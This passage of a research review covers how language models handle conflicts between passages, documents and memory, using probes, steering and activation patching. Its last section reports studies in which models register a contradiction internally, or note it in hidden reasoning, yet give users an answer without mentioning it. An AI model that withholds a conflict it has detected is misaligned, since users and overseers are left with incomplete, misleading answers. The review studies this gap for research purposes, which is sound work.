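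Other entries in the same table are higher, such as 0.231 for the 3B model on capital cities, but some come from very few prompts. The 8B model already answered almost every capital question from memory, so its 0.200 success rate towards memory could be one prompt out of five.

The scoring on code is also lenient, because any solution without the deprecated function counts as following the notice. A steering vector that made the model write worse code could therefore count as a success, and the table doesn't show whether the steered code still worked.

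The direction of steering also differs between experiments. By the definitions in their paper, Bae and colleagues push activations towards those of conflicting prompts to get answers from memory. In the SpARE experiment, steering towards memory made the activations look less like those of conflicting prompts. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* also steers towards memory by moving activations away from those of conflicting prompts. The difference could come from the tasks or the vectors, but it weakens the case that all three experiments move one shared conflict signal.

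*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* includes a more informative control. Its vector is the difference between the mean activation on a question alone and on the same question after a conflicting passage. It also builds vectors with agreeing passages and irrelevant ones, neither of which contradicts the model's memory. The table shows how many percentage points each vector added to the share of memory answers when steering towards memory:

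| Dataset | Vector from conflicting passages | Vector from agreeing passages | Vector from irrelevant passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ParaConflict | +71 | +57 | +58 |
| Macnoise | +27 | +21 | +16 |
| MemoTrap | +17 | +5 | +8 |
| CounterFact | +18 | +10 | +13 |

On ParaConflict, the vector from irrelevant passages gained 58 points, about four fifths of the 71 gained by the vector from conflicting passages. Much of the effect on this dataset comes from a general contrast between having a passage and having none. The irrelevant passages' share of the gain was smaller on the other datasets, and conflicting passages gave the strongest vector on all four. When steering went towards the passage on ParaConflict, the vector from conflicting passages raised passage answers by about 15 percentage points, from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the other two vectors raised them by less than 3 points each.

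The paper concludes that the vector represents more than general sensitivity to context. That seems right, but the extra part may not be the conflict signal. The paper kept only questions on which the model knew the right answer and still followed the false passage. So in its conflicting prompts, unlike the others, the passage contradicts the model's memory and the model is about to give an answer that disagrees with that memory. Either difference could explain the vector's extra strength.

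A vector built from conflicting prompts doesn't always steer the model's answer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) built one vector from prompts that presented information as an agent's stored memory and another, using the same method, from prompts that gave it directly as context. The memory vector moved the margin between the competing answers by 2.30 in the expected direction on its own prompts, but the direct-context vector moved it by only 0.32 on its own prompts. When applied to the direct-context prompts, the memory vector moved the margin in the wrong direction.

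### Swapping values that occur naturally

Steering along a direction can affect a model's answer, but the unedited model's activations might barely vary along that direction, or might vary for reasons unrelated to the choice between the passage and memory. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) designed a test for these possibilities in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*

Shih and colleagues gave models false claims about colours and changed only how authoritative each claim sounded. For example, they compared "The grass is definitely purple" with "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Models followed the confident version more often. They then found an authority direction using separate prompts in which the context and the model's memory agreed.

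For each pair of conflicting prompts, they swapped only the component along this direction. If the confident prompt had a value of 5 and the rumour a value of 1, they raised the rumour's value to 5 and left the rest of its activation alone. They also did the reverse, and repeated the swap at eight layers. With $p_H$ and $p_L$ as the rates at which the model followed the confident and the tentative claims, and arrows marking the swapped versions, their measure is

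$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}.$$

Swaps along the authority direction scored 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. The score is the sum of two effects, so swaps that fully reproduced the influence of the wording would score 200%. On average, each swap in Qwen2.5-7B reproduced about a third of that influence. The evidence is weaker for the other two models because some of the stricter controls scored nearly as high as the authority direction.

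The same paper gives a clear example of information that can be decoded but has little effect on the answer. Shih and colleagues took an authority direction from questions about US states and applied it to questions about countries, then did the reverse. Authority was almost perfectly decodable both ways, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but the transferred direction's largest effect on source choice at any of the 28 layers was 0.038. They edited only one layer at a time. Single-layer swaps had also been weaker on the colour questions, so editing several layers at once might have a larger effect.

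This is the best evidence here that a model uses a measured internal quantity when it chooses between a passage and its memory. But that quantity is the claim's apparent authority, which also varies when the claim is true, and the experiment did not require the model to register a contradiction.

### Components that serve both sources

Each attention block in a model contains several heads, which move information between positions separately. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* divided the influential heads into "context heads" and "memory heads". If context heads handled only the passage and memory heads only memory, researchers could disable one set and see how the conflict signal affected the other.

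Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that this division did not hold across different kinds of conflict. They worked mainly with Gemma-2b on questions about capital cities, setting the output of one component at a time to zero and measuring how each answer's probability changed. Some prompts contained a one-sentence contradiction, and others contained a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer.

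Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the passage answer's probability on one-sentence conflicts. Removing two of them had the opposite effect on the paragraphs. For example, removing head 3 of layer 9 raised the passage answer's probability by 0.13 on the one-sentence conflicts and lowered it by 0.17 on the paragraphs. They infer that influential heads carry passage and memory information together, and that a head's role depends on the output of earlier layers.

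Combining edits also gave uneven results. On the paragraph conflicts, the memory answer had a probability of 0.03 before editing. Editing the best component raised it to 0.12 and editing the best three raised it to 0.24, but editing ten raised it only to 0.14. This is a problem for any test that removes a "conflict detector", because later components may change their behaviour in response, and an effect measured on swapped names may reverse on whole passages.

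*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) reports that distinct sets of attention heads carry passage knowledge and remembered knowledge between tokens, and that heads compete only within each set. This is hard to reconcile with the finding above. The paper uses a probe that tracks any named entity through the layers by marking it with special tokens. The probe shows where information travels, while the other paper measures how the answer changes when a head is removed. The two papers also may not have tested the same kinds of conflict, so the disagreement is unresolved.

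The entity-tracking study also found that conflicting knowledge remains present across layers, while knowledge that both sources agree on builds up, and that the amount of knowledge determines how much it influences the output. This fits the simpler explanation of Zhao, Du and colleagues' curves, in which support for two answers builds up and the model gives the one with more support. A conflict probe could succeed in such a model by detecting that two answers are still present.

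### Removing the conflict direction

Editing activations in the middle layers can change which source a model follows, and Shih and colleagues' swaps suggest that at least one factor that naturally influences this choice works through a measurable direction in the activations. None of these experiments changes the conflict signal without also changing the preference for a source.

Two studies come closer. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) splits the signal from a conflicting retrieved text into two parts, one for the key information, such as a specific ingredient or rule, and one for the surrounding wording that makes it seem usable. Removing the second part shifted the margin between the answers in the right direction by 0.220 to 0.436. But the retrieved text conflicted with a skill the model was supposed to apply, not clearly with a remembered fact. The surrounding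 wording also has more to do with authority than with contradiction.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* builds steering vectors from the difference between two mean hidden states. One option is a vector that points from "in conflict" to "no conflict", which is the right kind of edit for testing whether the signal influences the answer. But the setting is long reasoning over images and text, where a conflict can arise partway through an answer.

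For the Taiwan example, the experiment would lower the conflict reading to the level of an agreeing passage. If $w$ is the conflict direction, with length 1, and $m$ is the average reading on agreeing prompts, the edit is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w - m)\,w.$$

The experimenter would first subtract from $w$ its component along the source direction, so that the edit doesn't directly push the model towards one answer. If the reading is 3.0 on the Taiwan prompt and averages 0.5 on prompts where the passage agrees with the model's memory, the edit moves the activation 2.5 units along $w$. The control moves it 2.5 units in a random direction.

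If answers changed no more than under the control, the model might not use the signal. It might also carry the same information in another direction or recompute it in a later layer, so the experimenter would have to repeat the edit at several layers. If answers changed more than under the control, the two-step account doesn't predict whether they should move towards Taiwan or Germany. A model that no longer registered the disagreement might follow the passage because nothing marked it as doubtful, or give the remembered answer as if the passage had agreed.

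## Conflicts between documents, within memory and during long reasoning

Almost every conflict probe described so far was built for passages that contradict a model's memory. Fouilhé and colleagues list two other kinds of conflict. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of text in the prompt contradict each other, as when a search system returns one page in which the US fights Germany in 1917 and another in which it fights Taiwan. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, and rephrasing a question can change the answer. A probe that flags the Taiwan passage might be detecting a conflict with memory specifically, or a pattern in the activations that any inconsistency produces.

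To find out whether a model represents conflicts with memory and conflicts between documents in the same way, researchers need to train a probe on one kind and apply it to the other without retraining. Separate probes for each kind could both succeed even if the representations differ. Suppose that at layer 14 a conflict with memory adds 1 to the first entry of an activation, and a conflict between documents adds 1 to the second. Separate probes would then succeed on both kinds, but a probe trained on memory conflicts, with weights $(1, 0)$, would output 0 for every document conflict.

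If two test documents disagree about Germany and Taiwan, one of them also contradicts the model's memory, so a probe that detects only conflicts with memory could still succeed. Documents that disagree about an invented person's employer would avoid this, because the model has no memory of that person for either document to contradict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats conflicts between documents as reducible to a form of context-memory conflict, but it bases this on which answers models give.

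### Six types of disagreement between documents

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* introduces ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 items. About 70% come unchanged from existing datasets, and GPT-5 helped create the rest by writing conflicting evidence or adding dates. The researchers paired each conflicting item with a consistent version, then trained a logistic regression for each type of conflict at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell the two versions apart.

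Most types reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers. The study shows the scores as curves and gives no peak score or layer number for each type, but it does describe how the curves differ:

| Type | What disagrees | Items | How the signal develops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | claims that hold at different times | 960 | levels off earliest |
| Ambiguity | facts about different people with one name | 1,000 | levels off earliest |
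| Perspective | opposing views on a question | 1,010 | peaks in the middle layers, then declines |
| Granularity | compatible answers at different levels of detail | 1,020 | falls, then rises again |
| Inferential | conclusions that clash after some reasoning | 787 | emerges later |
| Misinformation | correct and incorrect evidence | 1,004 | emerges later |

The researchers suggest that dates and names are explicit markers that early layers can process, while inferential and misinformation conflicts need reasoning or world knowledge. They report a similar order in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model with fewer layers.

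Two of the six types, granularity and ambiguity, aren't contradictions in the ordinary sense. Granularity items contain compatible answers by definition, and all the evidence in an ambiguity item can be true. One ambiguity item pairs a musician called Peter Cusack with a rugby league player of the same name. A probe that separates these items from their consistent versions may be detecting only that the evidence varies, rather than that it is inconsistent.

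The probes also did much better when comparing two statements directly was enough to reveal the conflict. On Perspectrum, a collection of arguments that openly affirm or deny a claim, AUROC was high and stable across layers. It was around chance on news articles from AllSides, which cover the same event from different political positions without contradicting each other outright. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) found a similar drop with a probe that detects text unsupported by its source document. Its F1 score was 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries but 0.75 on a dataset of mostly logical contradictions.

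### High probe scores and wrong answers

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered few of the questions correctly, even though its activations distinguished most conflicting items from consistent ones. The table gives accuracy on the three types that have one right answer:

| Type | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-OSS-20B | Best of seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | 19.5% | 63.2% | 68.0% (GPT-5) |
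| Misinformation | 27.5% | 51.8% | 61.5% (GPT-5) |
| Inferential | 24.8% | 35.7% | 44.3% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |

Temporal conflicts were among the earliest that probes could detect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the model was least accurate on them. GPT-OSS-20B had similar probe curves and was about three times as accurate.

Detecting a conflict and resolving it are different tasks, which makes the gap less surprising. One temporal item asks which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One document places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. Another, dated December 2038, marks his 14 years at Macquarie University. A probe can detect the conflict if the activations reflect the two competing universities. To answer the question, the model has to subtract 14 from 2038 to get 2024 and recognize that 2030 is later.

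The researchers attribute part of the failure to a bias towards the first document. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarised ambiguity items, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured contribution to its response. They averaged the model's activations on each document alone, then steered its activations on all the documents together towards that average. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal items and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones. They derived the steering vector from this order effect without using the conflict probes, so the improvement doesn't show that the model uses the conflict signal.

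### What else separates the paired items

The researchers made each consistent version by removing evidence from the conflicting one. They kept only the correct statements for misinformation, only those on one side for perspective conflicts, and only those about one person for ambiguity. One misinformation item, about whether the diabetes drug metformin reduces lung scarring in mice, has one correct statement and two false ones, so its consistent version has one statement instead of three.

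This gives a probe an easy cue. Suppose three conflicting items have two, three and three pieces of evidence, and their consistent versions have one, one and two. Ranking items by the number of pieces puts the conflicting item higher in eight of the nine possible pairs and ties in the ninth. The resulting AUROC is 8.5/9, or 0.94, without any information about what the evidence claims.

Removing evidence from an item can also remove traces of GPT-5's writing style. In the misinformation items built from scientific claims, GPT-5 wrote the opposing statements, which the consistent versions leave out. One of these statements, about metformin, opens with "Contrary to expectations", a phrase that signals disagreement by itself. Inferential items in which GPT-5 added the conflicting premises have the same style problem.

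The evidence on how much these cues matter is mixed. For inferential conflicts built from EntailmentBank, a dataset of science questions with step-by-step proofs, AUROC was high at every layer, including the first ones. The model could hardly have compared two chains of reasoning that early, so something shallower probably contributes. The consistent versions of the AllSides items also contain fewer articles, but the probes stayed near chance there. The number of pieces of evidence therefore can't explain every result, unless differences in article length hid that cue.

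The study reports no baseline for length, number of documents or wording. A better consistent version would replace the conflicting document with an agreeing one of about the same length, written by the same model. For example, both documents in the Mata item could place him at Macquarie in 2030.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) applies checks of this kind to contradictions within single statements, which involve neither a second document nor a remembered fact. Lee wrote 17 families of statements, each with a troublesome statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. For example, one statement describes an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time, and its control describes an object that is red on one side only. The probes used the last prompt token of Gemma 3 4B and were always tested on families they hadn't been trained on. Their balanced accuracy,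 the average of the accuracies on the two classes, reached 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. A classifier based on length scored 0.54, and classifiers based on wording scored at most 0.52. Shuffling the labels within each family rarely produced a score as high as the probes' (P = 0.018 after correction for the 35 depths tested).

That is better evidence for a response to inconsistency, but the test used only 85 statements. Lee also wrote every coherent statement as a control, so the probe may have detected some other difference between the controls and the rest. Gemma itself classified 58 of the 85 statements as "paradox", including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee suggests that the model may register a broad disturbance more readily than its particular source, and leaves open whether that reflects a shared signal or a habit learned in instruction training.

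### Conflicts that take effect during reasoning

Reasoning models write hundreds of tokens before they answer, and a contradiction in the prompt may matter at only some of them. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* therefore distinguishes objective conflicts from effective ones. An objective conflict, $C^o(x) = 1$, exists when two sources support facts that can't both be true. It is a property of the input $x$ and the model's memory together. An effective conflict, $C^e(t \mid x) = 1$, occurs when the model relies on the incompatible information at token $t$. Given the Taiwan passage, a model might reason correctly about the dates of the war for three sentences, then write that US troops fought in Taiwan. The objective conflict is present from the start, but the effective conflict begins in the fourth sentence.

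The study collected 7,522 reasoning traces from three models that take images and text and have 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one objective conflict, between image and memory, image and text, or text and memory. The text-memory prompts took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and listed wrong answers as possible reasons. GPT-5 divided each trace into short claims and labelled each as supported or as one of the three conflicts. Human annotators checked a tenth of the labels. Each token received the label of its claim, written $z_t$.

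Between 4% and 7% of the tokens belonged to conflicting claims, depending on the model. To keep the probe from simply ignoring conflicts, the researchers made mistakes on rare classes more expensive:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_{z_t} \log P(z_t \mid h_t), \qquad w_z = \frac{N}{n_z + 100},$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $N$ is the number of training tokens and $n_z$ is the number with label $z$. The 100 stops a very rare class from getting an extreme weight. With 10,000 tokens, of which 500 have a conflict label, a conflict token has a weight of $10{,}000/600 \approx 16.7$ and an ordinary token has one of $10{,}000/9{,}600 \approx 1.04$. A missed conflict then costs about 16 times as much as an equally confident false alarm. In the actual data, the conflict classes had roughly 8 to 12 times the weight of the ordinary class.

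The table gives the linear probe's results across the three models. A claim's score is the highest probability the probe assigns to any of the claim's tokens.

| Conflict | AUROC, single tokens | AUROC, whole claims | Conflicting claims caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text against memory | 0.92–0.97 | 0.98–0.99 | 96–97% |
| image against text | about 0.95 | 0.97–0.99 | 93–98% |
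| image against memory | 0.86–0.91 | 0.93–0.96 | 77–88% |

The scores for whole claims depend on claim boundaries drawn by GPT-5, which a detector running alongside the model wouldn't have. Classifying tokens individually, the probe correctly identified 88.7% of ordinary tokens but missed 46.6% of conflict tokens. In a trace of 1,000 tokens with 50 conflict tokens, it would flag about 27 conflict tokens and 107 ordinary ones. A detector could do better than that ratio suggests by combining evidence from neighbouring tokens.

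The labels limit what these scores show about conflict. GPT-5 marked claims that were wrong because the model relied on the wrong source. A claim in which the model rejected the false text would count as supported, even though the model had dealt with the same contradiction. The probe is therefore closer to an error detector, or to a source probe that runs throughout the answer. Every prompt in the benchmark also contains an objective conflict, so the benchmark can't show whether conflicting inputs leave a different trace from consistent ones.

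Among the conflict tokens that it detected, the probe identified the kind of conflict correctly for 99.4% of text-against-memory tokens and 94.8% of image-against-text tokens. But each kind came from its own dataset with its own prompt template, so a probe could tell the kinds apart by recognising the task. The image-against-memory prompts, for instance, required a four-step answer.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) corrupted the context in multi-step arithmetic problems. Linear probes detected the corruption almost perfectly but gave no useful information about whether the final answer was right. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that a signal lasting over many steps would be more informative than its highest value, but persistence didn't separate correct from incorrect answers either.

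### Contradictory facts learned in training

Researchers can't easily tell which contradictions a model's training data contains, so Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, added their own. They invented 2,000 people and had GPT-4o write a short biography of each, with made-up names for universities and companies. For 1,000 of these people, they included a second biography that gave a different university or employer. They then continued training GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B on the biographies.

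Pham and colleagues prompted a model with the text that the two biographies share, up to the point where they contradict each other. For one invented person, Niels Cavalli, the prompt ends "led them to University of". One biography continues with Ukopnwm and the other with Ohfgrgr, so the two possible next tokens are "Uk" and "Oh". The researchers used the logit lens to measure how much each attention and MLP block changed the probability of each token. In GPT-2 XL, the attention blocks contributed more than the MLPs, mainly at layers 21 to 47 of 48. In Qwen3-4B, the largest contributions came from the last four of its 36 layers.

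They also patched activations, replacing an attention block's output with what the same block produced on a prompt about a different person, who had only one biography and the same university or company. In GPT-2 XL, this made the intended token the model's first choice in roughly 5% to 20% of cases. Taking the replacement from a second copy of the model, trained without the contradictory biographies, raised the maximum to 27%, at layer 44. In Qwen3-4B, patching within the same model succeeded in up to 70% of cases.

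These results show where a model's choice between two learned answers can be changed. They don't isolate a response to the contradiction, because an answer with no competing answer may also depend on late attention blocks. Pham and colleagues compared the two candidate tokens with other likely tokens, but didn't take the same measurement for people who had only one biography. The effects also differed between universities and companies. Patching from the clean copy helped with companies, but at layer 33 of Qwen3-4B it lowered success on universities from 70% to 50%. Because of these differences, Pham and colleagues question whether the various forms of conflict are one phenomenon.

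### Layers and directions

| Conflict | Study | Model | What the method locates | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| passage against memory | Zhao, Du and colleagues | Llama3-8B | best conflict probe | 13–14 of 32 |
| passage against memory | Yen | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | best conflict probe | 20 of 28 |
| within one statement | Lee | Gemma 3 4B | best coherence probe | 18 of 34 |
| during reasoning | *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* | R1-Onevision-7B, Ocean-R1-7B | best token probes | 15–22 of 28 |
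| during reasoning | same | Llama-3.2V-11B | best token probes | 30–39 of 40 |
| within memory | Pham and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | most influential attention blocks | 21–47 of 48 |
| within memory | same | Qwen3-4B | most influential attention blocks | last 4 of 36 |

Conflicts within memory seem to take effect latest, but this is partly due to the methods used. Patching and the logit lens locate blocks that change the output, while a probe can detect information many layers before the model uses it. The two rows for passage against memory differ by a quarter of the network's depth even though they use the same dataset. The reasoning study reports peaks at about 70% to 80% of each model's depth, but it counts layer 39 of the 11-billion-parameter model as 78%. That model has 40 layers, so the correct figure is 98%, and the models agree less closely than reported. With this much variation between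 models, comparing layers can't show whether different kinds of conflict share a signal.

The direction of the signal is more informative. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) compares directions for a related problem, conflicts between instructions. It trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would obey. The probe direction for conflicts between a system message and a user was distinct from those for three conflicts based on social roles. This is evidence against a single direction for all instruction conflicts. However, the probes were trained on which instruction wins, so the model could still have a general signal that a conflict exists, alongside several directions for resolving it.

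None of these studies trains a probe on conflicts between passages and memory, then tests it on disagreeing documents, contradictory training data or long reasoning. The ContextConflict study trained a separate probe for each of its six types. The reasoning study trained one probe on all its conflicts together, but a four-class linear probe has separate weights for each class, so it can succeed without any common direction. The study argues that its three kinds of conflict share a substrate because all respond to the same probe-guided intervention. However, the intervention uses that four-class probe, so it doesn't need a shared substrate to work. For conflicts between text and memory, it also left the measured rate of conflict almost unchanged in two of the three models.

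A shared signal is therefore unproven. The invented biographies would suit a test for one, because the model's memory contains contradictory facts about 1,000 people and not about another 1,000, while the prompts for both groups look alike. Researchers could apply a probe trained on NQ-Swap to the activations at "University of" for both groups, and the probe couldn't rely on odd wording, an extra document or a difference in length. But the first group appears in twice as many biographies, so the probe might detect how familiar a person is instead of a conflict. To control for this, each person in the comparison group would need a second biography that repeats the same facts in other words.

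## Models that notice a contradiction but do not report it

A conflict probe reads a model's activations, but a user sees only its text. Suppose a probe classifies the Taiwan prompt as a conflict and the model replies "Taiwan" without comment. The model might be able to describe the contradiction if someone asked, it might be unable to, or the probe might have detected something other than a contradiction. Telling these cases apart takes three measurements on the same item:

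- the probe's reading, taken while the model processes the question about the war
- the prompted report, which is the model's answer when someone asks directly whether the passage contradicts what it learned in training
- disclosure, which is whether the model mentions the disagreement when the user asks only whom the US fought

| Probe | Asked directly | Unprompted | What this would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
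| conflict | yes | mentions it | the model encodes the conflict and reports it |
| conflict | yes | silent | the model can report the conflict but does not volunteer it |
| conflict | no | silent | the activations carry information the model cannot put into words, or the probe detects something else |
| no conflict | yes | silent | the probe missed the signal, the question prompted a new comparison, or the model tends to say yes |
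| no conflict | no | silent | nothing suggests that the model detected a conflict |

In the remaining combinations, the model mentions the conflict but the probe misses it, or the model denies it when asked. These cases would mostly indicate that the probe or the model's self-reports are unreliable.

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but does not express. The second and third rows of the table may both be examples, but a simple question brings out the information in the second row, while only a probe can detect it in the third. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues' classifier found but the models never gave are like the third row. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites two related findings. Azaria and Mitchell found that internal states tracked whether a statement was true even when the model's output was confidently false. Orgad and colleagues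 found that models encode signs of their own errors while giving the wrong answer.

Each measurement also needs a baseline from passages that agree with the model's memory. Suppose that, when asked, a model reports a conflict for 80 of 100 conflicting passages and 50 of 100 agreeing ones. Unprompted, it mentions a conflict for 20 of the conflicting passages and 2 of the agreeing ones. The raw gap between prompted report and disclosure is 60 points, but subtracting the false alarms reduces it to $(80 - 50) - (20 - 2) = 12$ points.

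A direct question also starts a new run and prompts the model to compare the sources, which it may not have done when the user asked about the war. A correct "yes" therefore shows that the model can find the conflict when asked. Only the probe gives evidence of whether the model registered the conflict originally, because it reads the original run.

No published study appears to have taken all three measurements on passages that contradict a model's memory, or even compared a conflict probe with the model's verbal report on the same items. Zhao, Du and colleagues trained probes but did not ask the models about the conflicts. Studies of disclosure mostly measure only text.

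### Disclosure when the passage contradicts memory

The best figures for recent models come from *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues sampled 150 difficult multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. For each question, a language model that did not know the right option wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were given this document in the prompt and had to write a justification of two to four sentences before choosing an option. Luo and colleagues added items from ConflictQA and FaithEval, a benchmark of misleading contexts, and used another model to judge whether each justification flagged the conflict.

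The five models usually adopted the document's answer on every dataset except FaithEval, whose false claims are easy to spot. The psychology documents misled them most often, and they flagged those least. All five were much more likely to keep their original answer when they flagged the conflict, although Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes flagged it and followed the document anyway.

The two thirds of responses that did not flag a contradiction are not all cases of suppressed knowledge. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly 80% of the time with a fairly weak memory of the answer, and a well-written document could outweigh that memory without producing much of a conflict. A probe might distinguish weak memory from suppressed knowledge, but Luo and colleagues did not use one.

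The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which chat products often hide, provided an intermediate measurement. Gemini and the two open-weight models flagged the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their justification, while Claude flagged it more often in its justification.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found a larger gap when a search tool or code executor returned corrupted results. In runs where an agent adopted the corrupted content, only 4.2% of final answers warned the user. When the code executor was at fault, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 87.9% to 96.0% of such runs, and the correct value in 64.2% to 73.0%. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries from search runs, and none of the corresponding answers warned the user. These conflicts may not all involve the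 model's memory, since a model can also catch a wrong result by working through the problem again.

Model size seems to matter too. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered a value in retrieved passages when the model held the original value in its weights. It counted a response as flagging the conflict only if the response gave both values and objected to the source. No model below seven billion parameters did this. It happened once at seven billion, and in a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B. The original scoring rule, which searched each response for one value or the other, had discarded all of these responses as undetermined. Other studies that score only which answer a model gives could also miss such disclosures.

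The conflict probes described earlier come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, which rarely disclose conflicts in this way. No one has published a conflict probe on most of the models that do sometimes disclose them.

### The closest match

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) comes closest to pairing an internal measurement with a verbal report, but its conflicts are between two documents that give incompatible answers to a question, not between a document and the model's memory. The main model, Qwen 0.8B, is very small.

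The difference between the model's average activations when it answered from one document and when it answered from the other gave a direction in activation space. On held-out items, this direction separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.994. Even when the prompt told the model to describe any disagreement before answering, only 35.3% of its responses did so. In one example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model replied only that the game came out in 1989.

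This looks like the third row of the table, but the internal measurement shows which document the model is using rather than whether it has noticed a contradiction. It works best on tokens where the model is already producing its answer, and readings at the end of the prompt were much weaker. Comparing the answer with the two documents would give nearly the same information. Better evidence that the model registers the disagreement comes from a small set of neurons that feed the direction used for this measurement. Their contribution was larger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or when the prompt had only one document.

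Assefa and Cho also looked for activations that predict disclosure. In Qwen, the best direction for the choice of document was at layer 13, around the answer, and the best direction for disclosure was at layer 17, just before the response began. The readouts were similarly separated in Gemma 3 1B, at layer 12 for the choice of document and layer 17 for disclosure. A model could therefore choose a document without entering the state that leads it to mention the other one.

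### Four studies of other conflicts

Four behavioural studies measure similar gaps between what models can report and what they volunteer or act on, but none tests a conflict between a passage and parametric memory. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) used contradictions between two facts in the same tax case. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) set a stored note about the user against a file of developer instructions; the "memory" in that study is text in the prompt. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) set misleading retrieved documents against accurate ones.

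| Study | Asked about the conflict | During the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 72% of answers acknowledge it | 22% state it, 36% hint at a tension, 42% do neither |
| Sadowski and Chudziak | the four most accurate models flag 75–83% | the same models decline to answer in 0–15% |
| Pandey | not measured | 5.1% mention it, 5.9% stop to ask, 89.0% do neither |
| Yu and colleagues | 12–51% acknowledge it when asked to reconcile the documents | measured as the safety of later advice |

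The tax study has the best control for the tendency to say yes. The researchers inserted 108 contradictions into cases from a benchmark on US federal income tax. In one case, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately in 2017. When asked to compute Alice's tax, GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the correct answer for the original case. When asked instead to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, it identified the contradiction. Given this check, the six models tested wrongly reported a contradiction in only 0% to 5.5% of unaltered cases, so a tendency to report contradictions regardless of the facts does not explain the high detection rate.

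Detection also depended on how strict the contradiction was. The four most accurate models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts about filing status but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents were not real contradictions, because a taxpayer can have a child who does not legally count as a dependent.

The 72% that Lee and colleagues report is harder to interpret. They tested five small and mid-sized models on eight pairs of roles, with 20 tasks per pair, but asked directly whether the roles were compatible only once per pair. The conflict might barely matter to some tasks, and then it is reasonable for an answer not to mention it. All eight pairs were opposites, so we don't know how often the models would report a conflict between compatible roles. Llama 3.1 8B, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly all direct checks, might do the same for a compatible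 pair. Lee and colleagues also found that the acknowledgement labels varied with the model used as judge.

Pandey ran 52 scenarios on three open-weight models, producing 1,383 scored runs. In one scenario, the user's stored note gave an old server address for deployments and the instruction file required a new one. Pandey used a keyword rule to decide whether each response disclosed the conflict. Any unusually worded disclosure that the rule missed was counted as silence, which would make the rate of silence too high, although Pandey calls it a conservative lower bound. This matters little for most runs, which contained no text at all.

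### Acknowledging a conflict and acting on it

A model can mention a contradiction and still give advice that ignores it. Yu and colleagues tested this in six simulated conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each had four turns, and the model's prompt accumulated retrieved documents along the way, some of them misleading. At the third turn the user asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and at the fourth to recommend an action. If acknowledging the conflict made models more careful, then the difference

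$$\Delta = P(\text{dangerous advice} \mid \text{acknowledged}) - P(\text{dangerous advice} \mid \text{not acknowledged})$$

should be clearly negative.

For four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the association between acknowledging a contradiction and giving dangerous advice was within 0.10 of zero and not statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often (51%) and gave the most dangerous recommendations (67%), while Mistral-7B had the lowest rates of both (12% and 18%). In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, acknowledgement predicted more dangerous advice.

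These numbers rest on poor measurements. A response counted as an acknowledgement if it contained certain keywords, and the word "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of acknowledgements. Small language models judged the danger and agreed poorly with human raters. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.12 and 0.38, compared with 0.66 between two humans. The judges overestimated danger by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, often because they mistook a discussion of risks for an endorsement. That error could itself make acknowledgement appear linked to danger, since responses that discuss conflicting evidence will often discuss risks too.

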